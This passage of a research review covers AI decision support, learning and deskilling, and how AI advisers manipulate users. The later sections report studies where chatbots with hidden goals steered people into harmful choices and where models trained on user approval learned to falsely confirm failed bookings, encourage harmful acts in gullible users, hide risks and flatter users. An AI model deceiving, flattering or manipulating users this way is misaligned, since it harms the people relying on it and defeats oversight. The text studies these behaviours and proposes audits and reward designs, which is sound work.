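A contrastive explanation says why the advice differs from the answer the user would probably have given. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested such explanations on the task of choosing an exercise for a fictional person. Their method has four steps:

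1. One model picks the exercise to recommend.
2. A second model, trained on choices that people made without help, predicts what a typical person would pick.
3. The software compares the two exercises on each consideration and keeps only the differences.
4. A language model turns the differences into a short text and adds any everyday facts the reader may lack.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates, but most people would probably choose resistance training. For the third step, the software scores each exercise on each consideration, multiplies the score by the importance that an expert would give it, and subtracts. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

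| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her fitness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Suits her preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive one leaves out her fitness and preferences and explains why pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle. For the swollen calf, a contrastive explanation might be that many doctors would suspect a strain because the patient twisted his leg, but his recent flight makes a clot more likely than the injury alone suggests.

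In the experiment, 628 online participants chose from seven exercises. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without AI, then another five alone. The simulated AI was right in ten of the 14. The table gives the share of right answers, adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks.

| | Middle 14 tasks | Last five tasks, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
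| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 47% |
| Contrastive explanation after the user's own answer | 57% | 43% |

Contrastive explanations raised people's later accuracy without AI by eight percentage points more than ordinary explanations did, with no detectable loss of accuracy during the middle tasks. Eight points is less than half a question out of five, but the session offered only 14 chances to learn. The 15-point advantage over having no AI is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers excluded people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20% of answers right but describe no such rule for the group without AI, where low scores were more likely. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

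It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting the user's mistake. People got 41% right afterwards when the software compared its recommendation with a randomly chosen exercise, and 47% when it used the predicted answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the person's actual answer did no better than using the predicted one, and people felt less competent and less free to choose when the AI criticised an answer they had already given. The prediction was also crude because it used one model for everyone, although people's choices varied a great deal. Buçinca and colleagues suggest modelling each user separately or, in medicine, comparing the advice with what the standard guideline recommends.

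Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Participants followed 58% of wrong recommendations with either kind of explanation. This may be partly because, whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the alternative it compared with that exercise was also wrong. A hospital that adopts contrastive explanations to teach its doctors will still need another way to keep them from following bad advice.

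### Choosing the help for each user and case

Explanations alone may suit one doctor and a full recommendation another, and the same doctor may need different help with different patients. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had software learn which help to give. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards which action works best in each situation, or state. Here the task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises, and five facts made up the state:

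- whether the user scored high or low on enjoying demanding thinking
- which of four concepts the question tested (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- how well the user had done on that concept so far
- how well the user had done on three questions at the start.

The four concepts and four two-way distinctions give 64 states. In each one, the software could choose among four actions: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Its reward was

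r = (1 − λ)·p + λ·d,

where p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly, d is 1 if she later answers a question on the same concept correctly without help, and λ is the weight given to learning.

The researchers first gave 142 people a mix of the four kinds of help and recorded the results. The Q-learning algorithm then used these results to estimate the reward from each action in each state. It repeatedly moved each estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus, when later rewards counted, the highest estimated reward from the next state. The resulting policy picked the action with the highest estimate. Setting λ to 0 optimised the policy only for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 optimised it only for learning.

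In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants gave more right answers under the accuracy policy than when they were always shown a recommendation and explanation. In the first, people who enjoy demanding thinking were right 75% of the time with this policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people who enjoy such thinking less were right 77% of the time with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

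These results meet the definition of complementarity, but the software had information no real system has about which of its recommendations were wrong. It usually withheld help in those cases, though with only two options, it could have done even better by recommending the other one. A hospital's system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, so its gains would probably be smaller.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, only people who get less enjoyment from demanding thinking learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, and even they learned no more than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, the learning policy had no detectable advantage over any other policy.

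Offering advice behind a button has a drawback. In the data, people who enjoy demanding thinking clicked the button 52% of the time, and the others only 21%. For some doctors, a button may therefore amount to having no advice.

The second experiment also raised a doubt about giving explanations alone. Among people less inclined to demanding thinking, those who always got explanations alone learned more than those who also got recommendations, but they also over-relied more. Apparently, a misleading explanation can convince even people who work through it. Gajos and Mamykina could not have observed over-reliance, because their AI was never wrong.

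### Today's decision and tomorrow's doctor

Whoever sets λ has to decide how many worse decisions to accept now for better ones later. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors are right in 85% of cases when they get a recommendation and 80% when they get only an explanation. Later, without help, they are right in 60% of cases if they had been given recommendations and 70% if they had been given explanations. The explanation then has the higher reward whenever λ is above one third. Over 200 patients, explanations would lead to ten more wrong decisions than recommendations, and the doctors would need about 100 unaided decisions to make up for them, provided the skill lasted that long.

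Giving doctors less help so that they learn more is harder to justify in a clinic than in a quiz, because the patients who may get worse care are not the ones who benefit. A designer can avoid much of this conflict by separating teaching from decision-making. The doctor could get the full recommendation while the patient is waiting and the contrastive explanation afterwards, or practise on past cases with explanations alone. When a case isn't urgent and a senior colleague will review the decision anyway, the system can safely leave more of the thinking to the doctor.

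The conflict between accuracy and learning may also be milder than the example suggests. Buçinca and colleagues tested a policy that gave the two goals equal weight. On each goal, it did not do reliably worse than the policy designed for that goal alone. But learning differed so little across all the policies that the experiment could easily have missed a real trade-off.

### Teaching people what a machine has discovered

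The explanations in each of these studies contained facts that experts already knew. A machine that outperforms people at a task may have found strategies that no teacher knows. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tried to extract such a strategy and express it in one line.

Participants managed a virtual kitchen in which a chef, a sous-chef and a server had to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each worker was quick at some jobs and slow at others. Sometimes it was best to leave a worker idle until a suitable job came up, and many participants found this hard to see.

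The researchers first had software work out the best possible policy, including the value of every action in every situation, assuming perfect play afterwards. They then recorded how people played without tips. For each candidate tip of the form "in this situation, do that", an algorithm went through the records and calculated:

- Value of a tip = average total, over recorded games, of (value of the tip's action − value of the player's action) wherever the tip applied

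It chose the tip with the highest value. This favours mistakes that are both common and costly over other differences between people and the machine. The calculation assumes that following the tip wouldn't greatly change which situations players ended up in.

New players then received this tip, one chosen by experienced players, one based on imitating the machine's most frequent actions, or no tip. With all three workers available, 1,317 people played three rounds. In the last round, 35% of those with the algorithm's tip ("Chef should never plate") played perfectly, compared with 24% of those without a tip.

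The effect was clearer in a harder version with 1,011 people, where the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice", which sounds wrong because the server is slow at cooking. Experienced players had suggested "Server should cook once". After four rounds without the chef, 19% of players with the algorithm's tip played perfectly, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. The imitation tip ("Sous-chef should plate twice") was also part of the best strategy, but it concerned the end of the game, when little could still change. Players who received it did worse than those with no tip.

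Many players ignored the algorithm's tip at first, then tried it and saw their results improve. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Those players also increasingly adopted other parts of the best strategy they hadn't been told about, such as having the server chop once. This suggests the tip helped them understand the kitchen better. But the tip stayed on the screen throughout, so without a withdrawal test we can't tell whether it worked as a boost, leaving players with a skill, or only as an instruction.

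The method also requires knowing the best policy, which is possible in a small game but not in medicine. Bastani and colleagues suggest learning from the records of the best human workers instead. They cite research on experienced physicians who had learned to order laboratory tests early in a patient's visit to avoid delays. A doctor working alone could take a long time to discover this, even though it can be explained in one line.

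Some machine knowledge is hard to explain in a sentence. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for patterns, then kept those that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and then tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. This is encouraging, since grandmasters have little left to learn from ordinary teaching. But the study had only four players, few positions and no comparison group, so practice or chance could explain some of the improvement.

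### Practising with a chatbot

A chat assistant could leave the thinking to the user, address her mistakes and give feedback in one conversation, but she can also ask it for the answer. Two of the kitchen study's researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, also worked on *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), which tested both possibilities in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some students practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a guarded tutor, which had information from teachers about common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI.

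During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the guarded tutor largely avoided this loss, but they did no better than those who had practiced without AI.

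Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, note that users of the plain chatbot asked for the solution in most practice conversations and did not realise they had learned less. They add that guarded tutors can discourage weaker students, and that students can get around the restrictions by using another chatbot. In their own experiment, they therefore left full answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them.

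In August 2026, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six alone. Most had an assistant that gave only guidance unless they explicitly asked for more. After each problem, one group read metacognitive feedback, meaning feedback on their thinking and learning. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding in the next problem. Another group earned ten points for a right answer reached alone or with guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full answer. A further group had both the feedback and the points.

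| | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Together, the two groups with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it. The difference was significant on the planned one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without. The points made people use the assistant less but did not help them learn, perhaps because people also gave up useful guidance.

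People who had both AI and feedback did about as well as those who had never had AI, so the feedback at most prevented harm. It is unclear whether AI alone did any harm, because the three-point gap between the AI-only group and the group without AI could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for an answer already protected people. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one, whereas most participants with AI in the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues used it mainly to get answers.

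People given contrastive explanations learned more than people without AI, but the people without AI in that experiment worked through 14 problems with no explanations. In the fraction experiment, everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, and AI had no measurable added benefit. In the food quiz, people learned about as much from explanations alone as from ordinary feedback with the same explanation. So far, AI advice has taught people more than unguided practice, but not clearly more than practice with good feedback. A hospital that already reviews cases with its trainees should compare a teaching system with those reviews before replacing them.

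### When the system teaches its own mistakes

A system that teaches better can also do more damage when it is wrong. The studies with the best results largely avoided this danger. In the food quiz every explanation was true, and in the reinforcement learning experiments even a wrong recommendation came with a true but unhelpful fact that participants could still learn.

In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people performed a simulated medical classification task, some of them with an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. Those who had the AI followed its wrong suggestions and went on making the same mistakes when they later worked without it. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people who used a system that recommended dengue too often likewise began to favour dengue before seeing its advice. The participants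 in these simulated tasks had little experience of their own to judge the advice by. An experienced doctor might resist better, but a trainee who learns to recognise clots with the system's help would be more like the participants.

A withdrawal test can detect inherited errors if it includes the kinds of case the system gets wrong. Suppose the system tends to miss clots in patients who also have a sports injury. If its former users miss more of these clots than doctors who never used it, but do equally well on other patients, they have probably learned the mistake from the system. Updating the software won't correct what they have learned, so the hospital should also show them examples of the error with the right answers. Doctors are unlikely to discover the mistake from their own cases, so the hospital may have to contact some of the injured patients they sent home and tell the doctors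 what it finds.

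## Testing and training the system so that it does not steer its users

Some systems steer users towards a particular choice, either because someone instructed them to or because steering earned a higher reward in training. This differs from misleading users by accident, as a system that tends to miss clots does. Evaluators can test for steering, and developers can make it less likely by changing what they reward.

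### Counting tactics and measuring effects

A test for steering can measure how often a system uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far it changes what people believe and do (its efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, for example, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, learned more about both, and then divided it again. A random third learned by chatting with Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with the same model, which had the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive participants or invent facts. The rest read cards that also favoured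 one fund.

The model or the cards promoted one side, and the table shows how many of the participants who started on the other side switched.

| | Cards | Chat, hidden goal only | Chat, hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, participants who chatted with the model that had both the goal and the tactics had 3.4 times the odds of switching of those who read the cards (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.5). Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 62% of participants who chatted with that model staked some of a real bonus on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In policy and health, the chats had no detectable effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus for a donation or a trial of a food supplement.

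To measure propensity, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind, perhaps because the model turned to them when participants resisted. Conversations in which the model maligned a group of people, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, were associated with more changes of mind. The count of tactics is uncertain, because the model that did the counting classified 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of difficult ones.

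The measure of efficacy has a different weakness. Participants who discussed two funds with a chatbot may have changed their minds because they understood the funds better, so the difference between the chat and the cards may not all be due to manipulation. The health cards also quoted invented users of the supplements and were unusually persuasive, which may be why the model seemed weakest in health. A hospital running such a test should add a group that talks to a neutral version of the system. It should also test its own staff, because results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

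Google DeepMind also uses these tests to decide when a model needs closer attention. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" in the company's safety framework, meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. A model far below that level could still persuade doctors to order needless scans, so a buyer can't assume that a model below it won't steer its users.

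### Chatbots with something to sell

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compared a neutral chatbot with two that had hidden goals. The 233 participants worked through imaginary financial choices, such as which product to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after talking to a chatbot. The neutral chatbot tried to help, while one of the two with hidden goals also had a list of psychological tactics.

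| Participants switched to a harmful option | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial choices | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional choices | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, a gap of 27 percentage points instead of 33. With either set of figures, the hidden goal caused the harm and adding tactics hardly increased it. The tactics did make people more suspicious in the financial scenarios, where 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the chatbot had only the goal. An auditor who searches transcripts for crude tactics may therefore miss a chatbot that has only a hidden goal, which does about as much harm and is harder to notice.

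Participants in that experiment had nothing to lose. In an experiment at the University of Bayreuth, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid people according to how well they invested. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose one of two providers. Provider A took two units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took six units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Both funds earned the same return, so the better provider was the one with the higher value of

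(payment − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee).

For a payment of 50 units, this is 48 × 0.91, or 43.7, with provider A and 44 × 0.97, or 42.7, with provider B. For 100 units, it is 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Provider A was better for payments up to 66 units and B for larger ones, regardless of market conditions, so the researchers knew for certain which choice was wrong.

Some investors consulted a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had instructions to promote a randomly chosen provider. Others consulted a human adviser who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider.

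| Source of the advice | Chose the better provider when the advice promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advice promoted the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot influenced investors more than ordinary people did. It also seemed to influence them more than professional advisers did, but this is less certain because only 200 investors consulted an adviser. A chatbot like this would have to promote the better provider about 56% of the time for investors to do as well as they would without advice. Being good at the task did not protect investors either. Among those who put in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the wrong provider.

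Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. But they learned only that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. They did not learn which choice would earn it, so they had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which way to correct for the bank's interest. A fuller disclosure might work better, although Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence.

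When asked neutrally which provider was better, the same model was right 99% of the time. Instructions to promote a provider were enough to make it give advice that could leave investors worse off than no advice. A hospital therefore learns little about a vendor's product by testing the well-known model it is built on. The hospital has to test the finished product, with the vendor's instructions in place, and test it again when those instructions change.

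### How a reward for acceptance produces overconfidence

In all these experiments, researchers told the chatbots what to promote. When Akbulut and colleagues instead told the model to help simulated participants reach a decision, only 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. But a system can learn to steer people without being told to if its developers reward the wrong thing.

Suppose a system advises doctors on whether to scan a swollen calf, and 80% of its recommendations are right. The software can word them plainly or overconfidently. With plain wording, doctors accept 90% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones; with overconfident wording, they accept 95% and 85%. The only options are to scan or not to scan, so a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The table shows the results for 100 recommendations.

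| | Plain wording | Overconfident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 8 | 17 |
| All advice accepted | 80 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 79 |

If the developers reward the system whenever a doctor accepts its advice, training will make the overconfident wording more common, because it earns 93 rewards instead of 80. A company will also end up with the overconfident wording if it tests both on its customers and keeps the one with the higher acceptance rate.

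The company would also see the benefit long before the harm. It needs about 110 recommendations with each wording to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the rise in acceptance from 80% to 93%, and it can count acceptances the same day. Having the same chance of detecting the fall in correct decisions from 84% to 79% takes about 950 recommendations with each wording, and the company has to find out what was wrong with every patient.

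The problem would remain even if the system were more accurate. Doctors accept more advice, both right and wrong, when it is worded overconfidently, so a reward for acceptance favours overconfident wording at any level of accuracy. As with the false deadline in the earlier example, such wording leads to more correct decisions only if the system is accurate enough, which here means right more than 90% of the time.

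### Models trained on users' approval

Companies that run chat assistants can collect a similar signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when developers train a model on this signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users approved or disapproved of its answers, and training made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until approval stopped rising.

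In one setting, the tool for booking users' tickets failed, and users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who approved if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In a third setting, users were undecided about a risky action, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences.

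These users were unusual because the researchers had designed them to reward harmful answers. In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such answers, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and appropriate advice to the rest, even when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible. Standard tests for toxic language and for undue agreement with users showed no change after this training, as expected when 98% of users receive normal answers.

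Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety-training examples, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

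All the users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn to give them, and their 2% result supports this for the kind of user they simulated. They found similar behaviour in a model about three times as large, but all these models are much weaker than current ones.

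### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. It steers people towards views they already hold.

The usual explanation for why models agree too readily with users is that people reward agreement when they rate answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three large collections of human ratings. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections. Much of this preference was for answers that correctly agreed with true claims. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website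 for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points.

Other evidence suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Later stages still mattered for some models. One model agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6% of the time after learning from examples and 93.5% of the time in its final version.

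Researchers disagree about how early in training models start giving in to users' objections. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that models that had completed only their initial training on text rarely dropped a stated answer because a user objected, while all the later versions they tested did. Yang and colleagues found that such early models abandoned right answers under pressure in 59% to 78% of cases. The results may differ because early models give unstable answers, which can change for reasons unrelated to the objection. Both groups found the problem in models that had learned from example answers, so a developer can't remove it just by ignoring users' ratings.

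These results don't contradict the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In ordinary preference training, the model usually has no information about the person who rates its answers, whereas a model trained on feedback from its own users can learn which of them to flatter.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained with scoring rules that played down those qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

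They found a larger effect when a model had information about the user. Across 14 models, inserting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The profiles were synthetic, but many products store similar information about real people. A hospital can check for this effect by comparing the system's answers to the same case with and without the doctor's profile.

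Yao and colleagues also found that, when an objection named a different answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Suppose the system recommends a scan and the doctor asks, "Isn't it just a strain?" If the system gives way as often when it was right as when it was wrong, she learns nothing about the patient from its change of answer. A tester can measure this by objecting to both right and wrong recommendations and comparing how often the system gives way on each.

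### When the system can change what users reward

Flattery earns approval by matching what a user already wants. A system could also earn approval by changing what she wants. In the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces this fixed reward with a family of rewards, written

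R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The symbol θ stands for what the person currently values. The same action with the same result can earn different rewards under different values of θ, and the system's own actions can change θ.

Suppose a doctor dislikes needless tests and approves of 30 out of 100 recommendations to scan low-risk patients. If she became afraid of lawsuits, she would approve of 80. A system that frightened her while she saw the first 20 patients might get only two approvals in that time, but it would get 64 over the next 80 patients. Its total would be 66, compared with 30 if it had left her values alone.

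It is hard to say what the system should have done, because the doctor's standards have changed. By her original standards it manipulated her into ordering needless scans, but by her new ones it gives excellent advice. The paper compares eight ways of defining the system's goal and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

There is little experimental evidence of such gradual influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two steps. They expect the risk to grow as methods for long-term training improve.

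### Rewarding verified outcomes

The most direct remedy for the overconfident wording is to reward the system when users decide correctly instead of when they accept its advice. The plain wording then earns 84 rewards and the overconfident wording 79, so training favours the plain wording.

For this to work, the developers should follow up a random sample of all patients, whatever the doctor decided. If they check only those who had a scan, they will miss clots in patients who were sent home without a scan. A system could then talk doctors out of scans without losing any reward, much as the model in the booking task avoided disapproval by talking users out of their trips.

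Another option is to reward the accuracy of the recommendation and ignore what the doctor does with it. Both wordings then receive 80 rewards, so training no longer favours overconfidence. But it doesn't discourage overconfidence either, and a language model may already have learned it from its training text.

A perfect record of outcomes would not prevent the system from manipulating doctors towards right answers. Suppose the system can identify 50 of its 100 recommendations as certain to be right, and the other 50 include all 20 mistakes. It uses a frightening message, which is as persuasive as the overconfident wording, for the 50 certain cases and plain wording for the rest. On average, doctors then accept 47.5 of the certain recommendations and 27 of the other 30 right ones, and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones. They make 86.5 correct decisions, compared with 84 if the system uses plain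 wording throughout. A reward for correct decisions therefore trains the system to frighten doctors whenever it is certain that a recommendation is right.

The usual measures of reliance would not reveal this, because doctors would accept 93% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, which looks slightly better than the 90% and 40% they accept with plain wording. A seeded-error test would reveal it only if the evaluator attached the frightening message to wrong advice, since doctors would then accept 85% of it. The doctors make more correct decisions as long as the system's certainty is justified, but they have lost much of their ability to catch its mistakes in the cases where nobody expects any.

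Developers therefore need to restrict how the system persuades users, as well as reward it for the decisions users reach. One way is to train the system on outcomes to choose its recommendation, but fix the form of its message in advance, for example as a list of the findings for and against a clot. This loses some advantages of a language model, such as fitting an explanation to the doctor's question. A looser rule would keep those advantages, but someone would have to check that the system follows it.

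### Rewarding reflection and penalising changed preferences

Developers could wait to ask for approval until users know how things turned out. A traveller who is wrongly told that her ticket is booked may approve of the answer that day, but not after she reaches the airport. Delayed feedback would discourage such false confirmations. It would do less about the model that talks people out of travelling, because someone who stays at home may never learn that the booking had failed.

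Users' feedback straight after the advice is a weak guide to whether a system is steering them. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 87% of participants found the chatbot with a hidden goal helpful. Investors in the Bayreuth experiment rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, although the share who chose the better provider was 53 percentage points lower in the second case. Greubel and colleagues suggest treating unusually low satisfaction as a reason to review the advice, but not as proof that it was bad.

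Later reflection would be more informative if the user also learned how the system had chosen its message. But none of these experiments trained a model on reflective judgements, so the benefit of doing so is unproven. Waiting also won't help with the doctor who has become afraid of lawsuits if her fear lasts, because she will still approve of the needless scans a year later.

A penalty for changing users' preferences addresses that case directly. The developers would record what doctors value before they use the system, measure it again later, and reduce the system's reward if the doctors' values had changed. They would need a comparison group without the system, since doctors' priorities also change with experience. The penalty would also have to distinguish good changes from bad ones. A doctor who learns that a long flight raises the risk of a clot will want more scans for travellers,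 and a system that avoided changing her mind would have to avoid teaching her this. Penalising every change could also encourage sycophancy, because agreeing with users is a safe way to avoid changing their preferences. The penalty is easier to defend if it applies only to changes that the task does not require, such as a growing fear of lawsuits.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

A company that earns money when users accept its advice has a reason not to look closely at why they accept it, so there is a case for an outside audit. Standard tests alone could miss the problem, as they did with the models that Williams and colleagues trained. They point out that harmful behaviour may appear only with inputs like those used in training, which outsiders normally can't see. An audit contract should therefore give the auditor examples of the training conversations, along with the reward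 and the system's instructions.

The auditor also needs enough real conversations. If a system mistreats 2% of users, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of them. The sample needs about 150 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the auditor must still recognise the problem. AI judges can help with blatant cases, but in the booking and risky-action settings they often failed to recognise harmful answers.

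With paired tests, an auditor can use fewer conversations to find behaviour that targets particular users. The auditor enters the same case several times and changes only what the system knows about the user, such as whether the user usually follows advice or has ordered more tests after legal warnings. Any differences in tone or choice of evidence must then come from the profile or from random variation, which the auditor can estimate by repeating each version. Williams and colleagues did this with two almost identical users, one of whom had traits that suggested gullibility, and the model gave them different advice.

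For some decisions, the auditor can also check the recommendations without reading the conversations. Greubel and colleagues propose screening for products that are worse than an available alternative in every circumstance. A firm that recommended one would have to document what about the client made it suitable. Few medical decisions have an answer as clear as the one fees provided in their experiment. But a hospital could still compare a system's scan recommendations with the opinions of doctors who have seen the records but not the system's advice, and check whether its errors mostly benefit the vendor.

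## Overseeing the system in use

An audit before launch goes out of date. The vendor updates the software, new doctors join, and those who have used the system for a year may check its advice less carefully than they did in the first week. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* warns that rare mistakes can be harder for users to detect, so a better system doesn't remove the problem. Microsoft wrote the framework for product teams, and it relies mainly on usability tests, surveys and other research with users, so a hospital also needs records from its own wards.

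### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own answer before the advice, for a random sample of patients | Whether the advice changed her mind, and whether the change was for the better | Having to answer first may change how she uses the advice |
| The advice as it appeared on her screen, with the software version | Whether an update or a personalised message changed how doctors respond | It doesn't show whether she read it |
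| Her final decision and the patient's outcome | Whether she was right to accept or override the advice | A missed clot may come to light at another hospital, or never |
| Time from seeing the advice to deciding | Acceptances too quick for any check | She may have studied the record beforehand, or left the screen open while she talked to the patient |
| Responses to seeded errors | How much wrong advice doctors catch | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
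| Results on occasional cases without the system | Whether doctors can still do the work alone | Doctors may try harder when they know it is a test |

If the hospital asked for a first answer on one patient in ten, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would make three extra entries. The hospital can use those entries and the outcomes to calculate the reliance ratios on real cases. To check how well doctors work without the system, it can repeat the withdrawal test with a few past cases every few months.

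These records also put the staff under surveillance. If managers use them to rank doctors, a doctor has good reason to enter a vague first answer, or to wait half a minute before accepting advice she hasn't checked. The records are more likely to stay accurate if each doctor sees her own results and managers see only the ward's combined results.

### What a low override rate means

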